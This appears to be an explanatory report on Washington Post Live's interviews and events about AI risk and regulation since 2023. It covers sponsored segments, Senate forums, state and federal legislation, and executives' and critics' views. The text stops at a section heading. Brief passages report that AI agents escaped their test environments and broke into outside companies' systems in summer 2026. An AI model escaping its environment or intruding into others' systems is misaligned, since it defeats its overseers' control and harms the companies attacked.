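# Washington Post Live's interviews and events on AI risk and regulation since 2023

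## What is Washington Post Live, and how do its AI events work?

Washington Post Live, or Post Live, is the events arm of The Washington Post. Post journalists interview officials, executives, researchers and campaigners onstage, usually at the newspaper's building in Washington, and the Post streams the interviews online. AI became a regular subject in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and Congress had begun to consider whether to regulate AI. Between then and late 2025, guests included the Senate majority leader, the White House science adviser, senior people from OpenAI and Google, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and some of the industry's better-known critics.

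The Post held an earlier live event on AI, called "Transformers: Artificial Intelligence", in March 2018. IEEE-USA, an American engineers' association, published the highlights. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young talked about possible regulation. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, discussed ethics with Meredith Whittaker, then of the AI Now Institute. Young and Whittaker returned for the later events, by which time Whittaker was president of the messaging service Signal.

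The interviewers come from the newsroom and the opinion pages. Cat Zakrzewski, who covered national technology policy, interviewed OpenAI's Anna Makanju. Yun-Hee Kim, a technology editor, interviewed the venture capitalists, and the columnist David Ignatius interviewed the generals and cyber officials. A separate staff produces the shows. The Webby Awards' *The Futurist Summit* (2025) lists the June 2024 summit as a nominee, with credits submitted by the Post. These name an executive producer, an editorial director and several producers at Post Live, as well as marketing staff and a "client partner", a title that media companies usually give to someone who works with advertisers.

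The Washington Post calls Washington Post Live "the newsroom's live journalism platform" in the notes to its podcast of the same name. People can register to attend events in person, watch the stream, or listen to the audio later. The podcast, *Washington Post Live*, carries many of the interviews and has about 1,700 episodes dated 2018 to 2025.

### The AI events since 2023

The Futurist Summit is Post Live's multi-session technology event, and its scope has varied. For October 2023, Washington Post Live advertised a summit on the race to "research, develop and regulate" AI. Washington Post Live (2024) announced a shorter programme for February on similar topics, with two members of Congress and a White House security official. The March summit covered technology more broadly, according to the agenda from Washington Post Live (2024), including the National Football League's streaming plans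 and tools that help blind people. The June summit returned to AI, a week after a cybersecurity programme for which Washington Post Live had scheduled the State Department's top cyber diplomat. Podcast notes from Washington Post Live suggest that the emphasis moved to medicine, manufacturing and the economy in 2025.

| Date | Event | Main guests | Named sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2023 | Interview on AI policy | Sens. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds | Not known |
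| 26 Oct 2023 | Futurist Summit | Sen. Chuck Schumer; Arati Prabhakar (White House); Alexandr Wang (Scale AI); Gita Gopinath (IMF); Meredith Whittaker (Signal); Frances Haugen (Beyond the Screen); Sneha Revanur (Encode Justice) | IBM, Intel |
| 6 Feb 2024 | AI programme | Reps. Don Beyer and Marcus Molinaro; Anne Neuberger (White House); Neal Khosla (Curai) | TechNet |
| 21 Mar 2024 | Futurist Summit: The New Age of Tech | Anna Makanju (OpenAI); Sens. Mark Warner and Todd Young; Stefanie Tompkins (DARPA); Pat Gelsinger (Intel); Adam Bry (Skydio) | Mozilla |
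| 6 June 2024 | Cybersecurity programme | Nathaniel Fick (State Department); Gen. Paul Nakasone; Kemba Walden | CrowdStrike |
| 13 June 2024 | Futurist Summit: The Age of AI | Reid Hoffman; Kai-Fu Lee; Maria Ressa; Gen. Mark Milley; Jen Easterly (CISA) | Nasdaq, IBM |
| 15 May 2025 | Post Next: Manufacturing, partly on AI | Barbara Humpton (Siemens); Rep. Michael McCaul; Sen. Todd Young | Samsung |
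| 12 Sept 2025 (podcast date) | AI in medicine | Technology and health care leaders | Not known |
| 17 Sept 2025 | AI in cancer care | Colin Murdoch (Isomorphic Labs); Ron Alfa (Noetik) | Pfizer |
| 23 Sept 2025 | Global AI Summit | Kristalina Georgieva (IMF); James Manyika (Google); Reid Hoffman; Siddhartha Mukherjee | University of Maryland |
| 19 Dec 2025 (podcast date) | The future of sports, powered by AI | Not known | Not known |

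The list is probably incomplete. A page titled *Washington Post Live* on the website of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's president promotes an undated interview in which Ignatius and the president discussed how universities could help the United States win the technology race.

### One afternoon in June 2024

The summit of 13 June 2024 best illustrates the format. According to the agenda from Washington Post Live (2024), doors opened at 1 p.m. for lunch and the programme ran from 2 p.m. to 5:30, followed by a reception where guests could meet Post writers and get a book signed by Ignatius. Post Live divided the afternoon into three themes.

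"The Next Leap in Innovation" began with the Post's AI columnist, Josh Tyrangiel, interviewing Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection. Hoffman brought an AI-generated "digital twin". The columnist Bina Venkataraman then discussed medicine with Renee Wegrzyn, head of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, and Regina Barzilay, an MIT professor who works on AI and health. John Zecca, Nasdaq's chief legal officer, spoke for the next fifteen minutes. Then two Post technology reporters tried the latest AI tools in front of the audience to see whether the tools could save time without giving away private information.

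For "The Global Race & Stakes", Kim interviewed Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who was running the Chinese AI start-up 01.AI, and then chaired a roundtable of Post reporters on which countries were ahead. Zakrzewski talked about elections with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

Post Live described the last theme, "Balancing Innovation & Safety", as covering trust and safety in the deployment of AI, along with national security. Ignatius conducted two of its three sessions, each half an hour long. He interviewed Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about warfare, and Jen Easterly, the director of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, about cyberspace. IBM, which sells AI, supplied and paid for the third session, the only one that was not about war or cyber defence.

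This report calls Nasdaq's and IBM's slots sponsored segments because the sponsors, not the newsroom, supplied them. They took up thirty minutes of about three and a half hours. The June page also lists a segment from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, at noon, an hour before the doors opened. That segment, with Mozilla's policy vice president Linda Griffin, actually took place at noon on 21 March and was left on the page.

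Viewers can tell a company's session from a newsroom session by the label "Content from", followed by the company's name, and by the interviewer. Newsroom interviewers have Post titles. In the company sessions, Zecca and Griffin were both interviewed by Kathleen Koch, whom Post Live lists simply as "Journalist". IBM's privacy and trust chief, Christina Montgomery, was interviewed not by a journalist but by Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that IBM helped to found.

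Both signals are easy to miss. In the June agenda, the words "Content from" appear in the list of speakers but not in the timetable, where Zecca's session is laid out just like Hoffman's. The label also identifies only who paid, and an unsponsored guest can have as much to sell as a sponsor. Lee's interview, for example, was a newsroom session, yet Post Live billed it as a chance for Lee to describe the latest advances from 01.AI.

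### What sponsors pay for

In 2009, the Post's business side tried to sell lobbyists places at private dinners. Digiday's *How publishers navigate the ethics of live events* recounts that a sponsor could get time with government officials and Post journalists for $25,000. The Washington Times (2009) reported that after a flier for the dinners leaked, the publisher, Katharine Weymouth, said that "this should never have happened", and the executive editor assured staff that the newsroom would not take part.

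Six months later the Post issued rules, which Benton's *Washington Post sets policy for newsroom participation in sponsored events* summarises. Post journalists would join company-sponsored events with newsmakers only if everything was on the record. Sponsors would not determine the content or structure. Events generally needed several sponsors, because a single sponsor, especially one with "a direct financial or political interest in the topic", could make the Post appear to be advancing that sponsor's interest. The executive editor could grant exemptions, for example where the topic was far from the sponsor's business.

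These rules protect the newsroom's own sessions but don't settle whether a sponsor can have its own, and publishers have differed on that. In Digiday's survey, an executive of the technology site TechCrunch said sponsors "can't buy their way on stage", while the Post let them make introductory remarks and let its editors invite them onto panels if they were newsmakers. The Post was also considering something closer to advertising. In Digiday's *Washington Post eyes national scale for its events business*, a Post executive said brands might sponsor events together with video made through BrandConnect, the paper's studio for advertisers' content. The present arrangement was in place by June 2018, when Washington Post Live (2018) listed three speakers at a tax event under "Content from PwC".

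The most hostile account is Corporate Crime Reporter's *Bank of America, The Washington Post and the Wall Between News*, from about January 2017. Bank of America was then Post Live's lead sponsor, and one of its executives had opened an interview with Newt Gingrich by praising the bank for ninety seconds. The newsletter reviewed roughly a hundred events and found none on Wall Street regulation, corporate crime enforcement or consumer protection. The Post's stated policy was that it "directs all editorial content including speakers, topics and moderators", and its spokesperson, Kris Coratti Kelly, replied that sponsors "do not have any say in the topic". Corporate Crime Reporter produced no case of a sponsor blocking a guest or changing a question. Its argument rests on the missing topics, which suggest sponsor influence but could have more ordinary explanations.

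That argument does not carry over well to AI. Regulation was near the centre of the AI events, and Post Live gave newsroom sessions to people whom the industry would not have picked, among them Whittaker, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. The better complaint concerns the sponsored segments themselves, because several of them argued for a policy:

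- IBM's session in June 2024 presented the case that open innovation "promotes AI safety", at a time when people in the field disagreed sharply about releasing powerful models openly.
- Nasdaq's covered the principles for "balanced and effective AI regulation", as seen by the legal chief of a company that uses AI in its products.
- TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, used its February 2024 segment for a conversation between its own chief executive and Anna Eshoo, a sitting member of Congress from California.

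None of these sessions included anyone with an opposing view. The TechNet case seems the most awkward of the three because the same programme included newsroom interviews with two of Eshoo's colleagues, and someone half-watching the stream could easily assume that all three politicians were appearing in the same kind of segment.

By 2025 Post Live had also departed from the old rule about multiple sponsors. Its podcast notes list only Pfizer, which sells cancer drugs, as sponsor of the programme on AI in cancer care. The Post may have changed the rule in the intervening fifteen years, or an editor may have granted an exemption.

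The Global AI Summit of 23 September 2025 also made it hard to tell a sponsor's session from the Post's own. UMBC's *Washington Post Global AI Summit* (2025) announced a free two-hour event in New York and online. It took place at the headquarters of Nasdaq, the previous year's sponsor. Maryland Today's *UMD to Serve as Presenting Sponsor of Washington Post's Global AI Summit* reported that the University of Maryland was paying and that its president would be on stage. A photograph in the University of Maryland's *Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All* shows the president, Darryll Pines, and the computer scientist Hal Daumé III in conversation with Luiza Savage, editorial director of the Post's own WP Intelligence. A viewer who looked for an outside interviewer to identify sponsored sessions would have been misled. Podcast listeners may have missed the session altogether, because the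 notes for the two episodes, including Washington Post Live's *Conversations from The Washington Post's inaugural Global AI Summit* (2025), list the other conversations and mention the university only as sponsor.

Other publishers hold similar events. Axios (2026) held its fourth annual AI policy summit in Washington in March 2026 with seven sponsors, including Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and the advocacy group Build American AI.

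### Ownership, layoffs and the period since

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned the Post since 2013. Amazon sells AI services and is a large investor in Anthropic, so Bezos has a stake in the rules that Post Live's guests discuss. He has intervened at the paper at least once, when he blocked its endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, as David Folkenflik reported in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (2026). There is no comparable evidence that he has intervened at Post Live. Amazon supplied none of the labelled segments at the AI events, and no Amazon executive was listed as a speaker at any of the three Futurist Summits. The Post also has a commercial agreement with OpenAI that lets ChatGPT summarise and link to its articles, but they signed it in April 2025, a year after Makanju's interview.

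On 4 February 2026 the Post laid off a third of its workforce, including more than 300 journalists. One of them, Caroline O'Donovan, posted that day about losing a job covering Amazon "for Jeff Bezos's Washington Post" (Washingtonian, *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff*, 2026). The executive editor, Matt Murray, called the layoffs "a strategic reset" and three weeks later told an audience that the paper was on course to break even (Capelouto, *Washington Post editor recounts layoff pain, pledges to take paper to profitability*, 2026). Post Live borrows its interviewers from the newsroom, so the layoffs leave it with fewer specialists to put on stage.

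It is unclear how the cuts affected Post Live. Events were supposed to be part of the recovery. TechRepublic's *Restructuring in the AI Era* (2026) describes the publisher's strategy as subscriptions, events and AI tools. But in late July 2026, the latest episode of the *Washington Post Live* podcast listed on the audio service TuneIn was still the one from 19 December 2025, about AI in sports. That episode shows that Post Live continued to cover AI after the September summit. It could not be established whether Post Live has held an AI event in 2026, since the Post could have ended the podcast but continued the events.

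## What did lawmakers and White House officials say about regulating AI?

Chuck Schumer had more power over AI legislation than any other guest who has discussed it on Post Live. When he appeared at the Futurist Summit on 26 October 2023, he was Senate majority leader and largely controlled which bills reached the floor. He was also running the AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings at which technology executives, researchers and campaigners briefed senators. He had hosted the second forum two days earlier.

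Schumer said that a broad range of the forum's panellists agreed on the need for federal investment in AI, as did "our Republican friends", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. "The minimum number that was talked about was $32 billion," he said. In the remarks MeriTalk quoted, he did not say over what period the government would spend the money.

The figure predates the forum. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it, proposed that the government work up to spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, among the participants, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Steve Case. Bajraktari may have brought the figure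 to the forum. *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, gives the total as 21 experts, including some from labour and civil society. A meeting about how to foster innovation was likely to favour public money for AI, so its agreement on spending is little evidence of whether the same people could have agreed on rules.

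Schumer said Congress needed to regulate AI but was less clear about what the rules should be. President Biden was about to sign an executive order on AI, which Schumer took as a sign that Biden was serious. But Schumer said there was "probably a limit to what you can do by executive order" and that "everyone admits the only real answer is legislative". Proposals would have to come in "months-type time", he said, rather than days, weeks or years. He hoped to have legislation before the presidential election of November 2024. If a full bill was not ready, he was willing to pass parts of it separately, such as watermarks for AI-generated content or a ban on using AI to deceive voters in federal elections. He said Congress might "have to move the most quickly" on elections.

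Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke later that day. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech execs fear future with AI* quotes her as calling Schumer "completely correct" and adding that there was "no question that much more will be needed". It is a little surprising that a White House official described a major order as insufficient several days before its release, but the admission did the White House little harm, since passing a law was Congress's job. Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, also called for legislation when she appeared in June 2024. Meredith Whittaker, who shared the October programme with Schumer and Prabhakar, doubted that Congress could stand up to the technology companies' lobbyists.

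### Heinrich and Rounds on the closed forums

Six weeks before the summit, on 12 September 2023, the Post's Leigh Ann Caldwell interviewed Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, for Post Live. They co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus and were among the senators who organised the forums with Schumer. The first forum took place the next day, and its 22 guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates.

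All senators could attend, but only the organisers among them could make remarks or ask questions, MeriTalk reported, and the session was closed to the press and the public. Schumer had argued in June that ordinary hearings, where each member asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for a technology that would have changed by the time Congress acted. Rounds told Caldwell that another reason for the private format was that some guests might be "a little bit more candid". He also pointed out that the organisers had invited people from the screenwriters' guild and the teachers' union as well as executives.

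Caldwell then asked about the most concrete plan available, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had just proposed. It would create a single federal regulator for AI, license AI companies, and clarify that the legal shield protecting internet platforms from lawsuits does not cover AI. Neither guest endorsed it. According to The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely*, both wanted the existing committees to lead, each handling AI in the industries it already oversaw. Heinrich wanted Congress to then "figure out where the gaps are and try to plug those gaps".

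Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, both leaned towards seeing AI mainly as a tool that banks, hospitals and carmakers use. On that view, the people who already oversee those industries are best placed to regulate it. If the main danger instead comes from the models themselves, whoever uses them, no existing committee or regulator is an obvious fit, and the case for a dedicated one is much stronger.

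Heinrich and Rounds differed on how much regulation to have. Heinrich repeatedly asked, "what's the threshold at which you begin to regulate something?" He thought the government should leave low-risk uses alone, but needed to be able to test a system that drives a car or runs other physical equipment, and to know "with a great deal of certainty" how it would behave. Rounds was more relaxed. He said the armed forces and financial firms had used AI for years, and "I think we can handle it". NM Political Report says he preferred "a light stand on regulatory activities" and wanted as much AI development as possible to happen in the United States, with protection for people's privacy. He thought partisanship was the most likely obstacle to a solution.

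Heinrich was also the more cautious of the two Democrats about when a law would pass. He told Caldwell that, unlike some in Congress, he did not expect one by the end of 2023, but he could see a package passing in 2024.

### Congress on stage in early 2024

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, appeared twice. Washington Post Live advertised him in October 2023 for a programme on AI and jobs, and he returned on 6 February 2024 with Marcus Molinaro, a New York Republican. Washington Post Live said the February session would cover "the big questions that could shape the path forward for AI". No news outlet appears to have reported what either of them said, so the session isn't evidence that the parties agreed or disagreed. Molinaro lost his seat that November, while Beyer kept his. Beyer's later work on AI safety gives a better idea of his views.

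Washington Post Live's programme for the Futurist Summit of 21 March 2024 billed Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and the remaining organiser of the Insight Forums, to discuss "bipartisan efforts in Congress to regulate AI". However, the remarks that survive in press accounts are about TikTok. Eight days earlier the House had voted 352 to 65 to make the app's Chinese parent company sell it or face a ban. Mozilla's *6 takeaways from The Washington Post Futurist Tech Summit in D.C* (2024) quotes Warner's worry that users' data could end up with Chinese spies. He had no objection to an American, British or Brazilian owner. Young agreed about the threat and said China "has weaponized our economic interdependence".

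Mozilla sponsored the event and chose the highlights in its post, so the senators may well have said more about AI rules than the post suggests. The podcast notes for Washington Post Live's *Sen. Mark Warner, Sen. Todd Young, and Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* (2024) list TikTok, American competitiveness in AI and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories. They do not mention AI regulation.

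Senators Warner and Young both discussed AI regulation elsewhere. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reported that Warner had written to AI companies in April 2023 urging them to take security seriously, and that he saw a global consensus for better regulation. Young told an audience at Notre Dame in April 2024 that Congress had to understand AI before regulating it but could rely on experts for that understanding. He compared AI to aeroplanes, which Congress regulates even though some members could not explain how they fly, according to The Observer (2024), a student newspaper at the university.

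Congress acted quickly on China, where the parties agreed, but took no comparable action on AI. Biden signed a version of the TikTok measure in April 2024, about a month after the summit.

### What came of the 2023 promises

Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their conclusions on 15 May 2024, after nine forums. Schumer had promised proposals within months, and he literally kept to that timetable, since this was less than seven months later. But the document was a "roadmap", not a bill. The senators said it was meant to inform "consideration of bipartisan AI legislation", which the committees still had to write. Heinrich and Rounds had described this approach to Caldwell.

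The roadmap kept the $32 billion figure. The Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2024) described it as at least $32 billion over three years, for developing AI and placing safeguards around it. But the roadmap adopts the commission's more ambitious target of at least $32 billion *a year* for AI outside defence, to be reached as soon as possible. This was a recommendation, and only the annual spending bills could fund it.

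The promised legislation had less success. Congress passed no comprehensive AI package in 2024. It also did not pass the election measures that Schumer had been ready to hurry through separately, so Americans voted that November without a federal law against deceptive AI in campaigns.

Schumer blamed this on Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, put some of the blame on Schumer. They argue that because the forums were closed, neither the press nor voters understood the proposals well enough to push for them, and that the roadmap had plenty about funding and little about guardrails. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the forums to the public. Encode Justice, whose founder Sneha Revanur spoke at the October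 summit, co-signed the request.

Their complaint about the roadmap's balance seems fair, but the causal claim is harder to accept. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections in an open meeting on the day the roadmap came out, and Republicans still blocked an attempt to pass them on the Senate floor. More open hearings might have built support over time, but it's hard to see them changing the result before the election.

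Schumer and Prabhakar turned out to be right about the executive order. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, it used a Korean War-era defence production law to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety test results to the government. Congress never wrote that requirement into a statute, so Donald Trump could end it as Biden had created it, without new legislation. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it.

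Congress has since passed at least one law about a harmful use of AI, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It does not cover how companies build or test AI systems. In that area, the Republican-led Congress of 2025 and 2026 mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

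### Federal law in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws' common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Heinrich's question about thresholds was which *uses* of AI were risky enough to regulate, but the states started from how powerful the model is.

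Lawmakers in Washington now argue about state law as much as about AI itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had appeared on Washington Post Live that February in an interview titled *Rep. Jay Obernolte on why bipartisan regulation is essential* (2025). The idea of a ban came back in a milder form in June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

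Beyer has taken the other side. On 19 November 2026 he, the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and the government would get emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, Beyer says they are still taking advice on the text, so there is no bill to vote on yet. Both plans have sponsors from both parties. Rounds hoped AI would not become a partisan issue, and it has been less partisan among the people drafting bills than on the Senate floor.

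Pressure to pass AI legislation grew during 2026. After AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside companies' systems that summer, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders. The coalition called the companies' promises of transparency a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for binding government standards (ARI, 2026). That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal, whose framework Heinrich and Rounds had sidestepped three years before, were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But at the end of September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was one on AI's electricity costs, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless".

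Democrats then won both chambers. Schumer, now minority leader, is trying to become majority leader again, and his record on AI has become an issue in the contest. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". The letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), proposes a select committee on AI and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had said earlier that month that one of his priorities would be protecting households from the energy costs of data centres.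 The race was undecided at the end of November.

Whoever wins will need votes from the other party, as Schumer did in 2023. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, nonetheless told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He reasoned that a crisis could overcome the president's opposition, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the bills Congress has to pass every year.

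## What did company executives and their critics say about AI's risks?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a former Google employee, was pessimistic about more than Congress. She told the October 2023 summit that the prospects for optimism about AI were "pretty barren ground". The Spokesman-Review quotes two of her reasons: the incentives "are not aligned for the social good", and people who want to restrain the companies are "outgunned in terms of lobbying power". Bad incentives are an ordinary reason to regulate an industry, as with pollution. Whittaker's position is bleaker because the companies that need regulating can also influence the people who write the rules.

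Frances Haugen took thousands of pages of internal documents from Facebook in 2021 and later co-founded Beyond the Screen, a nonprofit concerned with the harms of social media. She told the same summit that AI's growth had been exponential, that the systems were improving at things like "structured reasoning", and that it was dangerous to dismiss AI as a toy or "just a hype cycle". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had nearly the opposite worry, that hype would push immature systems onto the battlefield.

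If AI stopped improving tomorrow, Haugen's warning would lose much of its force, but most of Whittaker's complaint would stand because companies could still misuse the systems they already have. If a public-spirited nonprofit overtook the companies, Whittaker would presumably have less to object to, while Haugen's concern about what the systems could do would remain. But these are short quotations, and the two probably differed more in emphasis than in substance. Haugen also cares about corporate incentives, and became famous by telling Congress that Facebook put profit ahead of its users' safety.

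Haugen's claim is easier to check and has held up well. In September 2024, less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and other leading developers followed. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were capable enough to break into outside companies' systems, and some did.

Whittaker's record is more mixed. Congress still has no comprehensive AI law, as she might have expected, but lobbying is only one possible cause. Others are the filibuster and disagreement about what the rules should be. Campaigners have also sometimes won, even if they are outmatched. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted, and three states have since regulated frontier models.

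Sneha Revanur was the third campaigner at the summit, but press coverage of the day does not seem to report anything she said. *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* (Quach, 2024) gives some idea of her views. Revanur founded Encode Justice at 15 to organise high school and college students around AI, with funding from groups connected to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, among others. By June 2024 the organisation was asking governments around the world for rules to protect young people's livelihoods and rights.

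Linda Griffin of Mozilla, a sponsor, made a milder version of Whittaker's argument at the March 2024 summit. Griffin asked what the point of AI was if it stayed with a "handful of companies thinking about their bottom line". According to Mozilla's own account, Griffin wanted a "public counterpoint" to those companies, along with transparency, human involvement and some recourse for people when a system goes wrong. Mozilla competes with some of those companies.

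### OpenAI on elections, regulation and chips

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke at the March 2024 summit. According to the agenda (Washington Post Live, 2024), people had called her the company's "de facto foreign minister". Her surviving remarks are about elections. "It's four billion people voting," she said, though that figure is closer to the population of the countries holding elections that year than to the number of voters. She said OpenAI had many teams looking for people who abused its tools or got around its rules against election interference.

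Makanju said that generating AI content and distributing it were "quite different" problems. An AI company can refuse a request for a fake video of a candidate, or close the account of someone who keeps trying, but once the video exists, only the platforms that carry it can limit how far it spreads. This is why AI developers and social media companies promised to work together in the Tech Accord, a voluntary agreement announced a month earlier at the Munich Security Conference. Makanju called deception in elections "a whole of society issue". This is true, but it is also convenient for a company that makes the tools, because it spreads the responsibility widely.

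Four weeks later, at a different event, Makanju said deepfakes were getting better and could spread more disinformation, Semafor reported. But she said one of the things "that keeps me up at night" was poor access to broadband, which could prevent people from benefiting from AI.

Rijul Gupta, who also spoke at the March summit, has a commercial interest in the problem of deepfakes because his company, Deep Media AI, makes software to detect them. In photographs, the software examines details that people tend to overlook, such as wrinkles and reflections. In video, it tracks the movement of the face and lips and changes in the lighting, and in audio, which Gupta considered "uniquely dangerous", it analyses the sound waves. Gupta showed the audience two clips, one real and one made with OpenAI's technology. Most people identified the fake, and the software did so with a score of 100 out of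 100. The test was very small, and easy enough that most of the audience passed it unaided. A detector is most useful on the fakes that people miss, which Makanju expected to become more common.

According to the podcast notes for Washington Post Live's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (2024), Makanju also discussed regulating AI and the chip capacity the industry needed. Nobody seems to have reported what she said about either. Her remarks would be useful because the interview took place while OpenAI was changing what it asked governments to do. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. By March 2025, according to Axios (2025), the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China.

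An export rule from President Biden's last days in office let only 18 close allies import advanced American AI chips freely, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI asked that spring for more countries to be added to the unrestricted group, provided they committed to "democratic AI principles". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. That month, Altman returned to the Senate and said that meeting demand for AI would take more chips, data, energy and supercomputers. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

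Chips remained high on OpenAI's agenda after Makanju's interview, while the request for a licensing agency faded. This supports Whittaker's point about incentives better than any of her quoted remarks from the stage. A more charitable explanation is that the new administration was asking companies how to make America more competitive, and they were responding to that question. In either case, a company's statements about regulation don't reliably predict what it will ask for two years later.

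### Hoffman, Lee and Ressa in June 2024

Reid Hoffman was the most enthusiastic of the regular guests, but the notes for his June interview, Washington Post Live's *Reid Hoffman, Renee Wegrzyn & Regina Barzilay* (2024), list the risks of AI over the next decade as well as its possibilities. They also include his belief that everyone could one day have an AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip or writing and running a program, rather than only replying as an ordinary chatbot does.

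Hoffman brought along a "digital twin" that imitates how he looks and talks. In a video for Endeavor, a network that supports entrepreneurs, the twin introduces itself as a custom chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and trained on 20 years of Hoffman's content. It is in effect a deepfake made with Hoffman's consent, and a politician's opponents could use similar technology without the politician's consent.

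In January 2025, seven months after the interview, OpenAI released an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. Hoffman was right about the direction, but his forecast was hard to get wrong because he said only that everyone "could" have an agent and gave no date. The podcast notes don't list the risks he mentioned, so they don't show whether he included agents acting against their developers' wishes.

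Only part of Kai-Fu Lee's fifteen-minute conversation in Washington Post Live's *Kai-Fu Lee, Eva Dou and Gerrit De Vynck on China* (2024) survives. Lee, a former Google, Microsoft and Apple employee, was there to discuss 01.AI and what the notes call "China's ChatGPT moment". The phrase refers to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which introduced much of the world to modern AI. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so a Chinese company had a chance to introduce people there to modern AI.

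If China has had such a moment, it came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, one of Lee's competitors, released a capable reasoning model that anyone could download. Its app went to the top of Apple's American download chart. Lee was right that a Chinese company could do it, though he had hoped it would be 01.AI. In *Kai-Fu Lee*, a 2026 WSJ Leadership Institute interview in London, he said that the United States and China were winning different races, and that the leader depended on whether one meant models, business adoption, consumer applications, robotics or new devices. That distinction is more useful than asking who is ahead in "AI", and it would have helped the Post reporters who discussed the countries competing for leadership after Lee spoke in 2024.

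The notes for Washington Post Live's *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa on how AI could impact elections and democracy* (2024) contain only one quotation, that "Americans are really not prepared" for the 2024 presidential election. Ressa runs the Philippine news site Rappler, whose reporting on online propaganda under President Rodrigo Duterte helped her win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Ressa explained the worry more fully at Columbia University that October, when she presented research from The Nerve, a data forensics company she co-founded. She warned that Americans were still being manipulated online and would vote with "less shared reality, fewer facts and more fear, anger and hate" (Noel, 2024). In Makanju's terms, this is mostly a problem of distribution. Making an image generator perfectly safe would do little to solve it, because false and enraging posts spread well whether or not AI produced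 them. Ressa's claim is also hard to disprove, because an election can go smoothly even in a country whose voters no longer agree on basic facts.

### The Global AI Summit of September 2025

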